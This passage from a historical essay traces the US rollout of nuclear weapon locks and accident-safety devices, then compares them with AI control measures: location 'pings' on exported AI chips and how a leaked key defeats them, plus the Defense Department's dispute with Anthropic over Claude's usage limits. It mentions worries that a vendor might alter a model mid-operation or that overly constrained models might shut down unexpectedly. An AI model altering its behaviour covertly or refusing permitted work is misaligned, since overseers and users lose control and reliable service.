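The date of the committee's letter could help decide this, but the surviving date is doubtful. Staff notes for the September meeting give it as 29 May 1961, before Kennedy had decided to install any locks. If the year should be 1962, the members wrote on the same day as Wiesner, and Kennedy may have knowingly rejected their advice a week later. If they wrote during the summer of 1962, they were reacting to a decision he had already made.

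### Two mistaken accounts of the order

The armed forces cannot have finished installing the locks in September 1962, the date given in one common account. The Atomic Energy Commission did not expect to complete even the smallest programme before June 1963, and it expected Alternative V to take until August 1964. The account's cost of $23 million is roughly right for the planned programme.

By September 1962, Kennedy had not approved a schedule. In the briefing text that Lemnitzer sent to Bundy on 20 September, the staff wrote that Robert McNamara was still considering a schedule that the Joint Chiefs had proposed in August and would probably send Kennedy his recommendations soon. Two days earlier, Holifield was still warning against a premature decision to install the locks everywhere. The armed forces fitted the locks over a much longer period.

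The other mistake is some writers' guess that Alternative I left out Turkey and covered weapons in Germany or France instead. The guess was reasonable at the time. Bellovin recounts that the computer scientist Matt Blaze requested the order from the Kennedy Library, which then had Wiesner's memorandum declassified with parts blacked out. The description of Alternative I is missing from that copy of the White House papers. Researchers also knew that the Jupiters in Turkey still had no locks during the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, which suggested that the Turkish missiles had not been in the most urgent category.

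A fuller copy, released later, shows that Alternative I began with the Jupiter warheads in Turkey and Italy. The reasoning behind the guess also fails on its own terms. The alternatives were programmes of different sizes and not stages of one programme, and the smallest was not due for completion until eight months after the crisis. A missile could therefore be at the top of the list and still have no lock in October 1962.

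One catalogue entry for the two copies has the wrong date at the top. *NSA, Secret Memorandum from Jerome Bert Wiesner, Science Adviser to President Kennedy* (Rizzuto and Kelly, 2018) lists both under May 1963, which would put Wiesner's advice almost a year after the decision. The citation further down the entry has the correct year.

The correction about Turkey modestly supports the allied-control explanation. The smallest programme Wiesner thought worth offering covered the allied alert aircraft and the missiles in the two countries whose stability had most worried the Joint Committee in early 1961. But distrust was not the only possible reason to start with these weapons. Wiesner called them the critical systems because of their quick reaction time, high yield and long range, and a Jupiter fired without authority could have destroyed a Soviet city no matter who fired it.

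### Records that would settle the motive

Even the fuller copy of Wiesner's memorandum is incomplete. Both copies appear to lack a passage just before he judges the locks useful "despite the limitations of this equipment". The missing lines presumably describe those limitations and might show whether he thought the locks would resist a lone intruder better than a trained unit with its own technicians.

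A record of Kennedy's discussions with his advisers between 29 May and 6 June would be the most direct evidence of why he preferred Alternative V to Alternative III. Without one, the State Department's advice on the installation schedule would show what political problems he had in mind. If its officials wrote mainly about how the West German, Italian and Turkish governments would react to being singled out, the uniformity explanation would be much stronger.

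The committee's letters and any reply from Kennedy would also help, because he would have had to defend the locks on American ships to people who saw no use for them. The transcript of the hearing the committee planned for the afternoon of 18 September would help too, because officials from the Defense Department, the State Department and the Atomic Energy Commission were due to answer questions about the locks.

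The instructions for holding the codes might be the most revealing, since they would show how the government used the locks and not just how it justified them. General Maxwell Taylor, Kennedy's military adviser, had written that the people working on the devices needed to know where in the chain of command the code would be held. If the first instructions left the codes for American weapons with the units that held the weapons, the government can hardly have been trying to restrain those units. If the codes stayed at a higher headquarters, even for carriers at sea, the government probably was trying to restrain them.

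## Which weapons were locked first and which were protected against accidents

The sequence in which weapons received locks and accident protection is a second test of why the United States wanted the locks. Kennedy's order of June 1962 set out what he planned to buy, but what the government installed over the next thirty years, and how fast, depended on what it would pay for and what the armed forces would tolerate.

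If officials mainly wanted to restrain allies, they should have locked weapons in allied hands first and could have left weapons in the United States unlocked indefinitely. If they mainly wanted to restrain American commanders, American units in Europe should have received locks about as early as allied ones, and the bombers and long-range missiles at home soon afterwards. If they mainly wanted to prevent accidents, they should have started with the Strategic Air Command's bombers, which had most of the crashes, and bought hardware designed for crashes and fires at least as early as the locks. If they mainly feared an unbalanced individual, they should have locked the weapons on single-seat aircraft first and all others eventually, though this prediction is weaker.

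The order in which weapons were locked is imperfect evidence of why the president wanted locks. Engineers could lock only the weapons they had a workable lock for, and the armed services installed the locks. A long delay may therefore reflect a general's priorities rather than the president's.

### The slow rollout in Europe

The Jupiter missiles in Turkey were supposed to be locked first, but they still had no locks during the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962. So Kennedy had the Joint Chiefs order the American commander in Turkey to destroy the missiles rather than let anyone launch them without the president's explicit permission.

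This fits the allied-control explanation, since Turkey controlled the missiles themselves. But a launch required keys from both an American and a Turkish officer, so the order also guarded against an American turning his key too soon. The United States removed the Jupiters by the end of April 1963, so any locks they received were in use for a few months at most.

The programme stayed urgent without them. On 22 March, the National Security Council's *Assignment of Highest National Priority to Project PAL* (1963) gave locks for weapons based in NATO countries the highest priority a government project could have. In November, Kennedy (1963) approved procedures for drawing up nuclear weapons safety rules and asked for a summary of the general rules and the lock procedures.

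Sandia delivered its first conversion kits about seven months after the Atomic Energy Commission released the money, according to Stevens. The batteries and chargers for the coding devices proved unreliable in the field. The lock was also noisy, and engineers worried that someone could work out the code from the sound. The National Security Agency, the government's codebreaking service, tried for about two weeks to pick one and failed, but John Kane, a Sandia engineer, kept experimenting and found a way to do it.

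By mid-1965 Sandia had developed much more tamper-resistant systems, but no armed service had asked for them, so the laboratory shelved the technology. When Stevens toured NATO bases in 1968 with Carl Walske, the Pentagon's senior official for atomic weapons, he found that officers still resented the locks and were hostile to Walske because of them.

The gaps became obvious in the summer of 1974, when a Greek-backed coup in Cyprus and a Turkish invasion of the island brought the two NATO members close to war. Defense Secretary James Schlesinger reportedly learned that many of the shorter-range weapons still had no permissive links, and that some commanders in the two countries wanted the weapons for themselves. The armed forces took about two more years to finish installing the links. According to Stein and Feaver, about half of the American nuclear weapons in Europe still relied on crude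 mechanical locks in 1981, although Wiesner had presented such locks to Kennedy as a stopgap.

The locations of the locks fit the explanation that they were meant to restrain allies, but the slow pace of installation fits it less well. Officials who seriously expected an ally to seize a weapon are unlikely to have left many weapons unlocked for twelve years, especially in Greece and Turkey.

### Bombers and Minuteman missiles

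The Strategic Air Command got coded controls much later, and the Air Force did not have them on all its bombers and long-range missiles until 1976 or 1977. Some of these controls were outside the warhead. A coded switch on a bomber, for example, keeps the crew from releasing a weapon until they receive the code, even if someone has already unlocked the weapon on the ground. The Navy added a comparable control to its missile submarines only in the 1990s.

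The first locks in Europe came more than a decade before the controls at home, which is further evidence against the popular story about General Power. The later controls, however, were meant to guard against insiders, who worried officials by the early 1970s. They were not aimed at allies, who had no access to missile silos in Montana.

Bruce Blair, a former Minuteman launch officer who became a leading analyst of nuclear command, said that the missiles had locks before 1977 but that the Strategic Air Command had made them useless by quietly setting the codes to eight zeros, so that a missing code could never delay a launch. When he served in the early to mid-1970s, the launch checklist required crews to check that nobody had accidentally dialled any digit other than zero into the panel. When Blair told Robert McNamara about this in 2004, McNamara said he was "shocked, absolutely shocked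 and outraged". He had believed he had personally made sure that the missiles had working locks.

The Air Force denied the story in 2014, telling Congress that it had never used a code of eight zeros to enable a Minuteman missile.

Blair knew the checklist first-hand, but it does not settle the dispute. A crew might have kept the panel at zeros because that was the unlocking code, or because zeros were the neutral setting when nobody had entered a code. The Air Force's denial contradicts only the first explanation. A launch procedure from before 1977 would settle the dispute if it showed what a crew had to dial between receiving an order and turning the keys.

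Elliott (2005), in *US Nuclear Weapon Safety and Control*, accepts Blair's account and says the locks were activated in 1977, nearly twenty years after they were installed. But the gap could have been at most fourteen years, since the Defense Department had still not decided on Minuteman locks by August 1963, according to *The President and the Bomb*.

McNamara told Blair that he had regarded the Minuteman locks as essential to strict central control and to preventing an unauthorized launch. His reply is evidence of motive whichever of them was right about the codes. He gave it some forty years afterwards, but he had run the department, and only Americans could fire these weapons. If Blair was right, the locks restrained very little, because the organization they were meant to restrain could choose the code.

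### What happened at Goldsboro

The best-known case for accident protection predates Kennedy's order. On 24 January 1961, four days after he took office, the right wing of a B-52 on airborne alert failed near Goldsboro, North Carolina. Two four-megaton Mark 39 hydrogen bombs separated from the aircraft as it broke up. Five of the eight crew survived.

A Mark 39 could explode only after several devices had operated in sequence. Most of them responded to the events of a normal release, and the bomber's breakup produced similar events. The National Security Archive (2022) has posted Sandia's reports from the following month, which trace what each device did.

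The breakup of the aircraft pulled out the lanyards connecting it to the first bomb, just as a deliberate drop would have done. The bomb's parachute, a hundred feet across, then opened, and several more devices operated, including the thermal battery that powered the rest of the sequence. Only the arm/safe switch did not move, because the crew had left it at "safe". The bomb reached the ground almost intact.

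The second bomb's parachute did not open, so its arming sequence stopped at an earlier stage. The bomb broke apart on impact without exploding. The Air Force dug fifty feet into waterlogged farmland but failed to recover a part that contained uranium. It bought the right to forbid anyone else from digging there.

*One in a Million, Given the Accident*, a history by the Sandia engineer Weaver, quotes a 1969 memo about the first bomb by Parker Jones, who supervised safety studies at Sandia. Jones counted four safety mechanisms, three of which the accident had damaged or activated, and wrote that a "simple, dynamo-technology, low voltage switch" had averted a catastrophe.

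Jones did not trust that switch much. A small motor turned the switch when the aircraft supplied 28 volts, so a short circuit in a bomber breaking apart could in principle have armed the bomb. Stevens recounts a similar fault on the ground in 1962, when technicians found the ready/safe switches of four Mark 28 bombs in the armed position after the bombs came off alert at an overseas base. Paul Souder, an engineer in Stevens's division, spent seven months tracing the cause to a loose nut in a junction box on the aircraft, where it had connected an obsolete heating circuit to an arming line.

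Sandia had already designed a change that would have made the Goldsboro bombs respond better to the accident, but the Air Force had not yet installed the available kits. After the crash, the Air Force took bombs of this type off alert until it had modified them. Stevens adds that nobody was responsible for checking whether safety kits reached the weapons on time. The locks cannot have caused this delay, because no lock programme yet existed to compete with the kits.

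The accident frightened McNamara when he learned of it, according to Weaver. But the lock programme that Kennedy approved sixteen months later did not cover any B-52s.

### Strong links, weak links and unique signals

The Goldsboro bombs depended on switches that an accident could close. In the late 1960s and early 1970s, Sandia developed a different, three-part approach, which it called Enhanced Nuclear Detonation Safety.

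The first is isolation. Designers put the detonators and the components that fire them inside a metal barrier that keeps out stray electricity. Power for an intended detonation has to enter through openings in the barrier. Each opening has a *strong link*, a rugged mechanical switch built to keep power out even when a crash or fire wrecks the equipment around it.

A strong link moves only when it receives a *unique signal*, a pattern of events that the weapon's other circuits or an accident would be unlikely to produce. Elliott gives the usual length as 24 events and compares the strong link to a maze, with the signal as the route through it. One wrong event locks the device. If each event is one of two kinds, there are 2²⁴, or about 16.8 million, possible patterns. The probability of failure is not simply one in 16.8 million, because accidents do not generate patterns at random. Designers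 also choose a pattern unlike the steady voltages and repeated pulses that damaged wiring often produces.

The third part, the *weak link*, deals with accidents severe enough to destroy the barrier. It is a component that the weapon needs in order to explode and that fails early and permanently. A common example is a capacitor that stops working at a fairly low temperature. In a fire, the capacitor should fail well before the strong links or the barrier, so that any electricity that gets in later cannot set off the weapon.

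Modern weapons generally use two differently built strong links. One responds to a signal that shows a person intends to use the weapon, and the other responds to the motion of a proper flight. If each wrongly lets power through in fewer than one accident in a thousand, and the two fail independently, both will fail in fewer than one accident in a million. At Goldsboro, the fall might have triggered the second link, but a short circuit would have been very unlikely to produce the 24-event signal the first link requires.

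A unique signal looks like the code for a permissive link, but it is meant to prevent accidents rather than unauthorized use. It does not have to be secret and is usually unclassified, because publishing it does not make a fire any more likely to reproduce it. It therefore does little to stop a knowledgeable person. Stevens points out that the two kinds of switch should also operate at different times. A safety switch should close as late as possible, after the crew is committed to the target, to minimize the time the weapon is exposed, while a lock should open as soon as the order arrives, to avoid delay.

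### One in a billion and one in a million

The one-in-a-million figure comes from a standard that Walske set in March 1968. Earlier requirements had used the same odds, but it was unclear whether they applied per weapon, per year or to the entire stockpile. Walske saw that if each of 10,000 weapons had a one-in-a-million chance of going off by accident, the country would face a risk of about one in 100, which no official could defend in public.

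He therefore set separate limits:

| Situation | Highest permitted chance of a premature nuclear detonation |
|---|---|
| Normal storage and handling | 1 in 1,000,000,000 per weapon over its lifetime |
| Abnormal conditions, such as a crash or fire | 1 in 1,000,000 per weapon for each accident or exposure |

For 10,000 weapons in normal conditions, the first limit gives a total risk of about one in 100,000. The second limit applies after an accident, so the total risk also depends on how many accidents there are. Thirty weapons in accidents would add a risk of about one in 33,000 if every weapon met the standard.

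Nobody could show that the existing weapons met the safety standard. There had been too few accidents to estimate the small probabilities involved, and the designers' calculations assumed that parts would behave in a fire roughly as they did on a test bench. Between 1969 and 1972, Sandia heated and crushed real components and found that they did not. The plastic in ordinary circuit boards charred and began to conduct electricity, connecting circuits that the designers had kept separate.

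Walske had told the Atomic Energy Commission that he did not expect the new standard to add time or cost to weapon development. He had set a demanding limit without asking for money to meet it. The standard applied to new designs and left open what to do about the thousands of weapons already in service.

### From a known remedy to a retrofit

New weapons were comparatively easy to fix. When the tests exposed a problem in the Walleye glide bomb's warhead, which was just entering production, Sandia had production stopped and the few finished units recalled, then added fuses to the design. By the mid-1970s, the strong-link system was the normal choice for new bombs and warheads.

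Older weapons took much longer to protect. Bob Peurifoy, who became Sandia's director of weapon development in 1973, concluded that the bombs carried by alert aircraft were unsafe and proposed refitting them. Two Sandia vice presidents objected that a refit would suggest the laboratory had made mistakes, that new weapons would soon replace the old ones, and that the money would be better spent on research. In November 1974, Peurifoy's superior, Glenn Fowler, wrote to the Atomic Energy Commission asking the government to retire or refit seven types of weapon over the next ten years and replace four others. Until then, he wanted alert aircraft to carry the older weapons only on missions that national security absolutely required.

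Stevens describes the response as mostly delay through further studies. Sandia showed visitors a display of burned circuit boards, which openly angered two senior officials. One was Don Cotter, who had demonstrated the prototype lock to the Joint Committee in 1961 and was by then the Pentagon's chief official for atomic weapons.

The studies confirmed enough of the problem that Sandia drew up a schedule of retirements, refits and replacements in 1977. In March 1979 the Defense Department endorsed the goal but accepted only two of the proposed refits. It wanted more study of ten other weapon systems and excluded seventeen. It preferred to replace old weapons, and would consider refits only if they did not interfere with the production of new ones. In April 1980 Sandia's president, Morgan Sparks, told a House committee that the budget did not include the funds requested for even the accepted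 work. In the end, only three refit programmes went ahead, though early retirements and changes in deployment dealt with some of the other weapons.

The worst remaining case was the SRAM-A, a short-range missile that B-52s carried on alert. Sandia's managers again raised concerns about its safety with the Energy and Defense Departments in 1988 and got what Stevens calls evasive answers. The government acted only after Senator John Glenn heard about the problem on a visit to Sandia in 1989 and the *Washington Post* reported in May 1990 that the missile was still on alert. Defense Secretary Dick Cheney had the missiles taken off the alert bombers the next month and made the ban permanent in December.

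In June 1990 the House Armed Services Committee also asked three physicists, Sidney Drell, John Foster and Charles Townes, to review the safety of the stockpile. The Drell panel found that only slightly more than half of American nuclear weapons had the strong-link system, twenty-two years after Walske's standard and sixteen after Fowler's letter. It judged that weapons without the system fell short of the established safety criteria. About a quarter of the weapons had the newer type of explosive that is much harder to set off by fire or impact.

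Stevens took part in most of these disputes, usually on the losing side, and his account is openly partisan. He admits that others could tell the SRAM-A story differently. But the dates and the Pentagon's written reply of 1979 do not depend on his opinions. Weaver, relying partly on other sources, also found that approval and money for urgent improvements routinely took years or decades.

### Whether the locks delayed accident protection

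Set side by side, the two histories make it look as though the locks came first and accident protection got what was left.

| Date | Locks | Accident protection |
|---|---|---|
| 1961 | Studies of locks for NATO | Goldsboro; existing safety kits not yet installed |
| 1962–63 | Kennedy's order, then highest national priority | Sandia's safety specialists begin to move to lock work |
| 1968–70 | Locks in Europe still incomplete | Walske's limits; Sandia conceives the strong-link system |
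| 1974 | Gaps discovered during the Cyprus crisis | Fowler's letter |
| 1976–77 | Links completed in Europe; controls on bombers and Minuteman | First bomb with the full system reaches production |
| 1979–80 | | Pentagon accepts two refits; budget omits the money |
| 1990 | | SRAM-A off alert; about half the stockpile has the system |

There is evidence that the locks took people away from safety work. In 1963 Sandia added a section for permissive links to its weapon-system safety division. Later that year, after the Commission moved more lock research to Sandia, the division's supervisor assigned the whole division to that work. Sandia had no group responsible for designing weapons to be safe in accidents until 1968.

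The White House also seems to have cared more about the locks than about preventing accidents. When Henry Kissinger, Richard Nixon's national security adviser, reviewed old presidential directives in 1970, he reissued Kennedy's order on locks but rescinded two on safety, including one that guaranteed the Atomic Energy Commission a part in safety decisions. The Joint Chiefs' stockpile review of 1975 to 1977 was supposed to cover safety, security and control but concentrated on control. This is limited evidence that the Chiefs cared less about safety, because they left nuclear detonation safety to a separate joint study already under way.

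The wish to keep locks and safety separate once counted against a safety proposal. After a B-52 accident over Spain in 1966 scattered plutonium from two bombs, an Air Force committee under the physicist Edward Teller recommended putting a mechanical device inside every bomb to keep an accident from causing a nuclear explosion. Jack Howard of Sandia urged Teller to think carefully first, because the Livermore laboratory's version would have mixed safety with use control (preventing unauthorized use).

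Work on the locks probably did not cause most of the delay. The intensive lock research was over by mid-1965, but Sandia did not set up its design-safety group until three years later. Until the heating tests, its engineers also did not understand how badly ordinary components behaved in a fire, so extra staff in 1963 might have just added more switches of the old kind.

Safety work competed for staff mainly with reliability work. In 1967 Tom Brumleve, a safety specialist at Sandia's California branch, wrote a memo called "Let's Get Serious About Nuclear Safety". He wrote that far more people were assessing whether weapons would work than whether they were safe. Managers recalled the memo and kept a single copy.

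Lock research probably also helped make weapons safer. Stevens based his 1968 proposal for safer weapons on the advanced technology that the laboratories had developed in the mid-1960s, and he recruited an engineer who had worked on defeating locks. The strong link shared its basic idea with Don Wilkes's pulse-operated switch, which had led to the lock.

For the years after 1974, cost and readiness explain the delay much better. The clearest case is the B61-5, the first bomb to reach production with most of the new safety features. The Air Force planned to carry it on the F-4, an ageing fighter-bomber that lacked the wiring to send the unique signal in flight, so Sandia put a bypass switch on the outside of the bomb at the Air Force's request. The Air Force proposed to set the switch to bypass when loading the bomb and leave it there for the whole alert, which would have disabled one of the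 two safety barriers throughout.

Sandia objected in December 1977, noting that F-4s had recently suffered several electrical faults, one of which had operated a safety component in a bomb. Leon Smith, who had helped develop the first locks, thought the crew could wait until the last opportunity before takeoff and still meet the readiness deadline. The reviewers nevertheless recommended approval. The bomb had both a lock and the safety device, so the two did not compete here. The Air Force accepted the lock but bypassed the safety device because using the device would have meant rewiring an old aircraft or adding a step before takeoff.

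The armed forces were also reluctant to install the locks. They left many weapons unlocked until the mid-1970s and saw no need for Sandia's better designs in 1965. If locks had been crowding out accident protection, the armed forces should have finished them sooner. Neither locks nor accident protection made a weapon more useful in war, and both advanced faster when someone outside the armed forces pushed for them. Kennedy and the Joint Committee backed the locks in 1962, but accident protection had no comparable sponsor until Glenn and the House committee took it up.

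The locks may therefore have delayed accident protection by two or three years in the mid-1960s. But they cannot explain most of the delay from 1974 to 1990, when the remedy existed and officials declined to pay for it.

Several kinds of records would test this estimate. Sandia's staffing and budget figures for 1962 to 1968 would show how many people left safety work for lock work and whether they returned when it ended. If they moved to reliability or new research instead, the locks did not cause the shortage of safety staff. The production schedules of the Commission's factories would show whether the highest-priority order of March 1963 delayed safety kits. For the later period, the most useful records would be the Defense Department papers that rejected refits in 1979 and left them out of the next budget. If officials spent the money on coded controls, the two programmes competed for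 funds, but if they spent it on new warheads or cited the time that aircraft would be off alert, the reasons were cost and readiness.

Comparing weapons would also help test whether locks displaced accident protection. If they did, weapons that never received locks should have received strong links sooner. Elliott's table of which weapons had which features in 2005 is a poor basis for this comparison. It lists two B61 models with the most advanced locks and no strong-link system, although the B61-5 had the system in 1977, when it was already standard for new designs. A reliable comparison would need the date each type of weapon received each device, taken from the modification records.

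## Control measures that security agencies have accepted or resisted for AI

American officials have recently had to decide on several measures to control who can use AI and how. Location checks on exported chips would restrain foreign owners of American hardware. Usage terms set by Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, restrained the Defense Department. Research on making AI systems more predictable could eventually restrain the systems themselves. Officials have mostly supported the checks and the research and fought the usage terms, but the measures differ in more than whom they restrain.

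### Location checks on exported chips

The United States has restricted sales of its most advanced AI chips to China since 2022. An export licence records where a chip is supposed to go, but officials cannot easily check where it ends up. Smugglers can order chips through a company in a permitted country and ship them on to China.

The U.S. House of Representatives' *Chip Security Act* (2025), which members of both parties introduced in May 2025, would give the secretary of commerce 180 days after enactment to require location verification for the chips the bill covers. Chipmakers would also have to report possible diversion, and the Commerce Department would have to study further security methods, according to the Washington Examiner's *Pass the Chip Security Act*, an opinion piece in favor of the bill.

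Companies could comply through inspections of their facilities, their own attestations, or "pings", which are signals exchanged with the chip itself, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), which relays reporting by MIT Technology Review. Pings depend on the hardware, while inspections and attestations depend on honest and attentive people, much as American custody of warheads in NATO depended on a guard.

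Even a ping is a weaker restraint than a permissive action link, because a chip in the wrong country keeps working. The bill's supporters emphasize this. *The Chip Security Act*, a defense of the bill by an advocacy group, the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, quotes a clause that forbids reading the bill as requiring a "kill switch or geofencing mechanism". A kill switch would let someone disable a chip remotely, and a geofence would stop it from working outside a permitted area.

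In 2024 analysts at RAND and at the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, proposed going further, with chips that would periodically need a new digital licence. A smuggled chip would stop working, or slow down, when its licence ran out. This is the closest equivalent to a coded lock, since the owner could keep the chip indefinitely and still need a code from someone else to use it. The clause that the bill's supporters quote appears to rule out requiring such licences.

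If the United States put locks on nuclear weapons to restrain its allies, the closest modern equivalent is measures on exported chips. One large difference is that the United States kept possession of the warheads it stationed with allies, while an exported chip belongs to its buyer, who may reasonably object to a device that reports on it to a foreign government.

### How a ping locates a chip

The usual design for a ping relies on the fact that no signal travels faster than light. It works as follows:

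1. Before export, the manufacturer stores a secret cryptographic key inside the chip and keeps a record of the matching public key.
2. A trusted server in a known place sends the chip a new random number.
3. The chip signs the number with its secret key and sends it back. Nobody can prepare the answer in advance, because the number is new each time.
4. The server uses the public key to confirm that the right chip answered, and measures how long the answer took.
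5. The server converts the time into the greatest distance at which the chip could be.

If the round trip takes *t* seconds, the chip is at most *ct*/2 kilometres away, where *c* is the speed of light, about 300,000 kilometres a second. A chip that answers within 5 milliseconds is therefore at most 750 kilometres away. It is usually much closer, because signals in optical fibre travel at about two-thirds of the speed of light and network equipment adds delays.

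Suppose a company is licensed to use chips in Malaysia, just across the strait from a server in Singapore. The nearest part of China, the island of Hainan, is roughly 2,000 kilometres from Singapore, so a reply from the chip within 5 milliseconds rules out China. A reply after 25 milliseconds shows only that the chip is within 3,750 kilometres, so it could be on a slow network in Malaysia or in a data centre in southern China.

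The owner can delay a chip's response but cannot make it arrive sooner, so a fast response is strong evidence that the chip is nearby, while a slow one proves very little. Several servers can narrow the area, because the chip must lie within range of all of them.

A ping does not identify the building a chip is in, and near a border it may not even identify the country. If a data centre is 50 kilometres from China and the server is beside it, only a reply within about a third of a millisecond rules out a chip on the Chinese side, and ordinary networks are rarely that fast.

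It also doesn't show where the chip was an hour earlier. A chip that doesn't answer might be in a smuggler's warehouse, but it might also be broken, switched off or installed on a network with no outside connection, so officials would still have to send someone to look. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund points out that the bill allows periodic on-site audits, which would suit offline installations.

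A ping cannot show who is using the chip, either. A Chinese company can rent computing power from a data centre in Malaysia, and pings will correctly place the chips in Malaysia. The scheme also depends on the key staying secret. Anyone who extracted it could use a small computer near the server to answer for a chip thousands of kilometres away. The early nuclear locks were similarly weak against an organized group.

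### Nvidia's objections and China's complaint

Nvidia, which designs most of the affected chips, is the main American opponent of mandatory checks. Its slogan is "No backdoors. No kill switches. No spyware." A back door is a hidden way into a device, and Nvidia argues that one built for a trusted government would eventually let hackers in too.

The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *Congress' Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities* applies this argument to location checks. The argument is much stronger against a kill switch, because an attacker who took control of one could shut down a data centre, while an attacker who could only trigger a ping would learn roughly where a chip was. It still has some force against location checks, since any new component that answers messages from outside can contain mistakes. Sandia's engineers had a similar concern about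 every circuit that went into a warhead.

China has raised the same issue as a buyer of chips. On 31 July 2025 the country's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, summoned Nvidia over alleged back doors in the H20, a chip Nvidia had designed for the Chinese market to comply with American export rules. The regulator cited American lawmakers' calls for tracking features in exported chips and claims by American experts that Nvidia already had mature technology for tracking and remote shutdown. Nvidia denied that its chips had back doors, and the regulator published no technical evidence of any.

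The complaint may have been partly a bargaining move, since China was also encouraging its companies to buy Chinese chips. But the proposal had given a foreign government grounds to distrust American hardware before Congress required anything. The Kennedy administration largely avoided this drawback of restraining foreign customers because its allies had no alternative supplier for most of the weapons.

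Nvidia also questions whether tracking is needed and feasible. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, has said there is "no evidence" of chips being diverted, which the bill's supporters dispute. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible".

Representative Bill Foster, a Democrat who cosponsors the bill, gives a different account of Nvidia's private position. He told MIT Technology Review in November 2026 that when he discussed the technical side with Nvidia's representatives, they reacted with "yeah, of course we can do this". Newsroom America notes that Nvidia did not respond to requests to confirm this. Foster wants the bill to pass and has nothing in writing, so his account isn't conclusive. But Reuters reported a year earlier that Nvidia had built optional software that could estimate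 a chip's location from communication delays. Nvidia probably can build a basic check and would rather the government not require it.

Commercial interests affect both sides. Nvidia wants to sell in China, and GeoComply, which sells location checks, cowrote one of the papers urging Congress to act, *The Chip Security Act* (2026), with ASF.

### The Act's progress in Congress

The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill, but its sponsors then looked for a faster route through the annual defense bill. The House sponsor's proposed amendment of June 2026 was milder than the original bill (Huizenga, 2026). It would have started with an assessment of possible mechanisms and the development of incentives for the industry to adopt them. Huizenga also asked for ways to tell whether someone had illegally "diverted or accessed" a chip. "Accessed" covers remote use, which a location check cannot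 detect.

By mid-November senators were considering three chip-security bills for the defense bill, including the Chip Security Act. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026), citing a Bloomberg report, says that Senator Tim Scott, the last lawmaker whose approval was needed, agreed on 3 December to attach three export-control bills. The most prominent is the AI Overwatch Act, which would ban sales of Nvidia's more powerful Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months.

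The Chip Security Act is probably among the three. *Republican Senator says US must pass chip export-control law now* (IANS, 2026) reports that Senator Jim Banks said a few days later that export-control legislation by Senator Tom Cotton, the bill's Senate sponsor, was "baked into" the package. Banks was still urging the Senate to vote, so no law yet required a location check. The final text could be closer to Huizenga's assessment than to the original mandate.

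Restricting foreign access to AI technology is fairly popular. In a survey for the defense forum where Banks spoke, 57 per cent of Americans supported strict limits on selling the most advanced AI chips to China and 36 per cent opposed them.

### The Defense Department's dispute with Anthropic

American defense and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024. By January 2026, Anthropic's terms for the Defense Department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, allowed offensive cyber operations, the analysis of foreign intelligence, and other uses that the company prohibited for ordinary customers. The terms still prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which an AI system would use deadly force without human direction.

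Anthropic could not technically enforce these limits or see the department's prompts, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). The limits were therefore much weaker than a coded lock, and closer to the rule that an American custodian must not hand over a bomb without orders.

The department tolerated the limits for more than a year. During that time, its security agency cleared Anthropic for top-secret work after eighteen months of vetting, and in July 2025 the department gave the company a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million.

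The dispute began that autumn, when the two sides discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, a department-wide AI platform. The department wanted permission for "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept the two on surveillance and autonomous weapons. In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put "any lawful use" language into every contract for AI services.

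Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave practical reasons for the limits. He argued that Claude was not reliable enough to fight without human supervision, given the harm a mistake could do. He thought AI surveillance could reveal things about Americans that existing law had not anticipated. He said the company did not object to particular military operations and repeatedly offered to help the department move to another supplier.

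Hegseth told Anthropic that its concerns were understandable but that no supplier would hold a veto over the department. Emil Michael, the under secretary who led the negotiations, complained that Anthropic's leaders had told him in December 2025 that the department would have to call the company in real time to request an exception to either limit. If so, Anthropic would have been like a headquarters holding an unlocking code, and a commander could have lost time waiting for an answer. The court found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any part in operational decisions beyond its usage terms.

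On 24 February Hegseth gave Anthropic until the evening of 27 February to accept. If it refused, he would designate it a "supply chain risk", a label that lets the government exclude a supplier for security reasons. He might instead use the Defense Production Act to compel the company to provide Claude without the limits. The two threats were hard to reconcile, since the first implied that Claude was dangerous to national security and the second that it was essential to it.

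Anthropic refused on 26 February. The next day President Donald Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do any business with it. In early March Hegseth formally designated the company under two laws, and the department told its offices to remove Claude within 180 days. On 4 March, the day after the designation became official, Michael wrote to Amodei about a revised contract, saying "we are very close here".

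### What the courts decided

The two laws define supply chain risk differently, and the courts reached opposite results. Under the older law, the risk is that an "adversary" might sabotage or maliciously subvert a system. On 27 August Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco ruled that Anthropic did not fit this definition and that the government had unlawfully retaliated against the company for its public criticism. She also struck down the wider bans. Lin accepted that the department was free to choose its suppliers, but not that it could impose these penalties.

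Michael had justified the designation partly by suggesting that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behavior during a military operation. The government later backed away from the claim that the company had access to deployed models, and conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose workings nobody fully understands. Lin also noted that agencies were still working with Anthropic, and cited news reports that the National Security Agency had begun using Anthropic's new Mythos model around April.

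The second designation rests on a 2018 law that covers manipulation of a product by "any person". On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the designation by two votes to one. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Challenge to Pentagon's Supply Chain Risk Label* (2026) explains that the majority did not require a bad motive. In the majority's view, it was enough that Anthropic shapes Claude's behavior each time it trains a new version.

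The majority took the department's operational worry seriously. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that "overly constrained AI models" might shut down unexpectedly and cause an operation to fail (quoted in Reuters, *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic*, 2026). General Lemnitzer had a similar worry about the nuclear locks. But a contract term could not shut Claude down the way a missing code would have kept a weapon locked. The majority's concern applies better to limits trained into a future version of the model than to the two terms in dispute.

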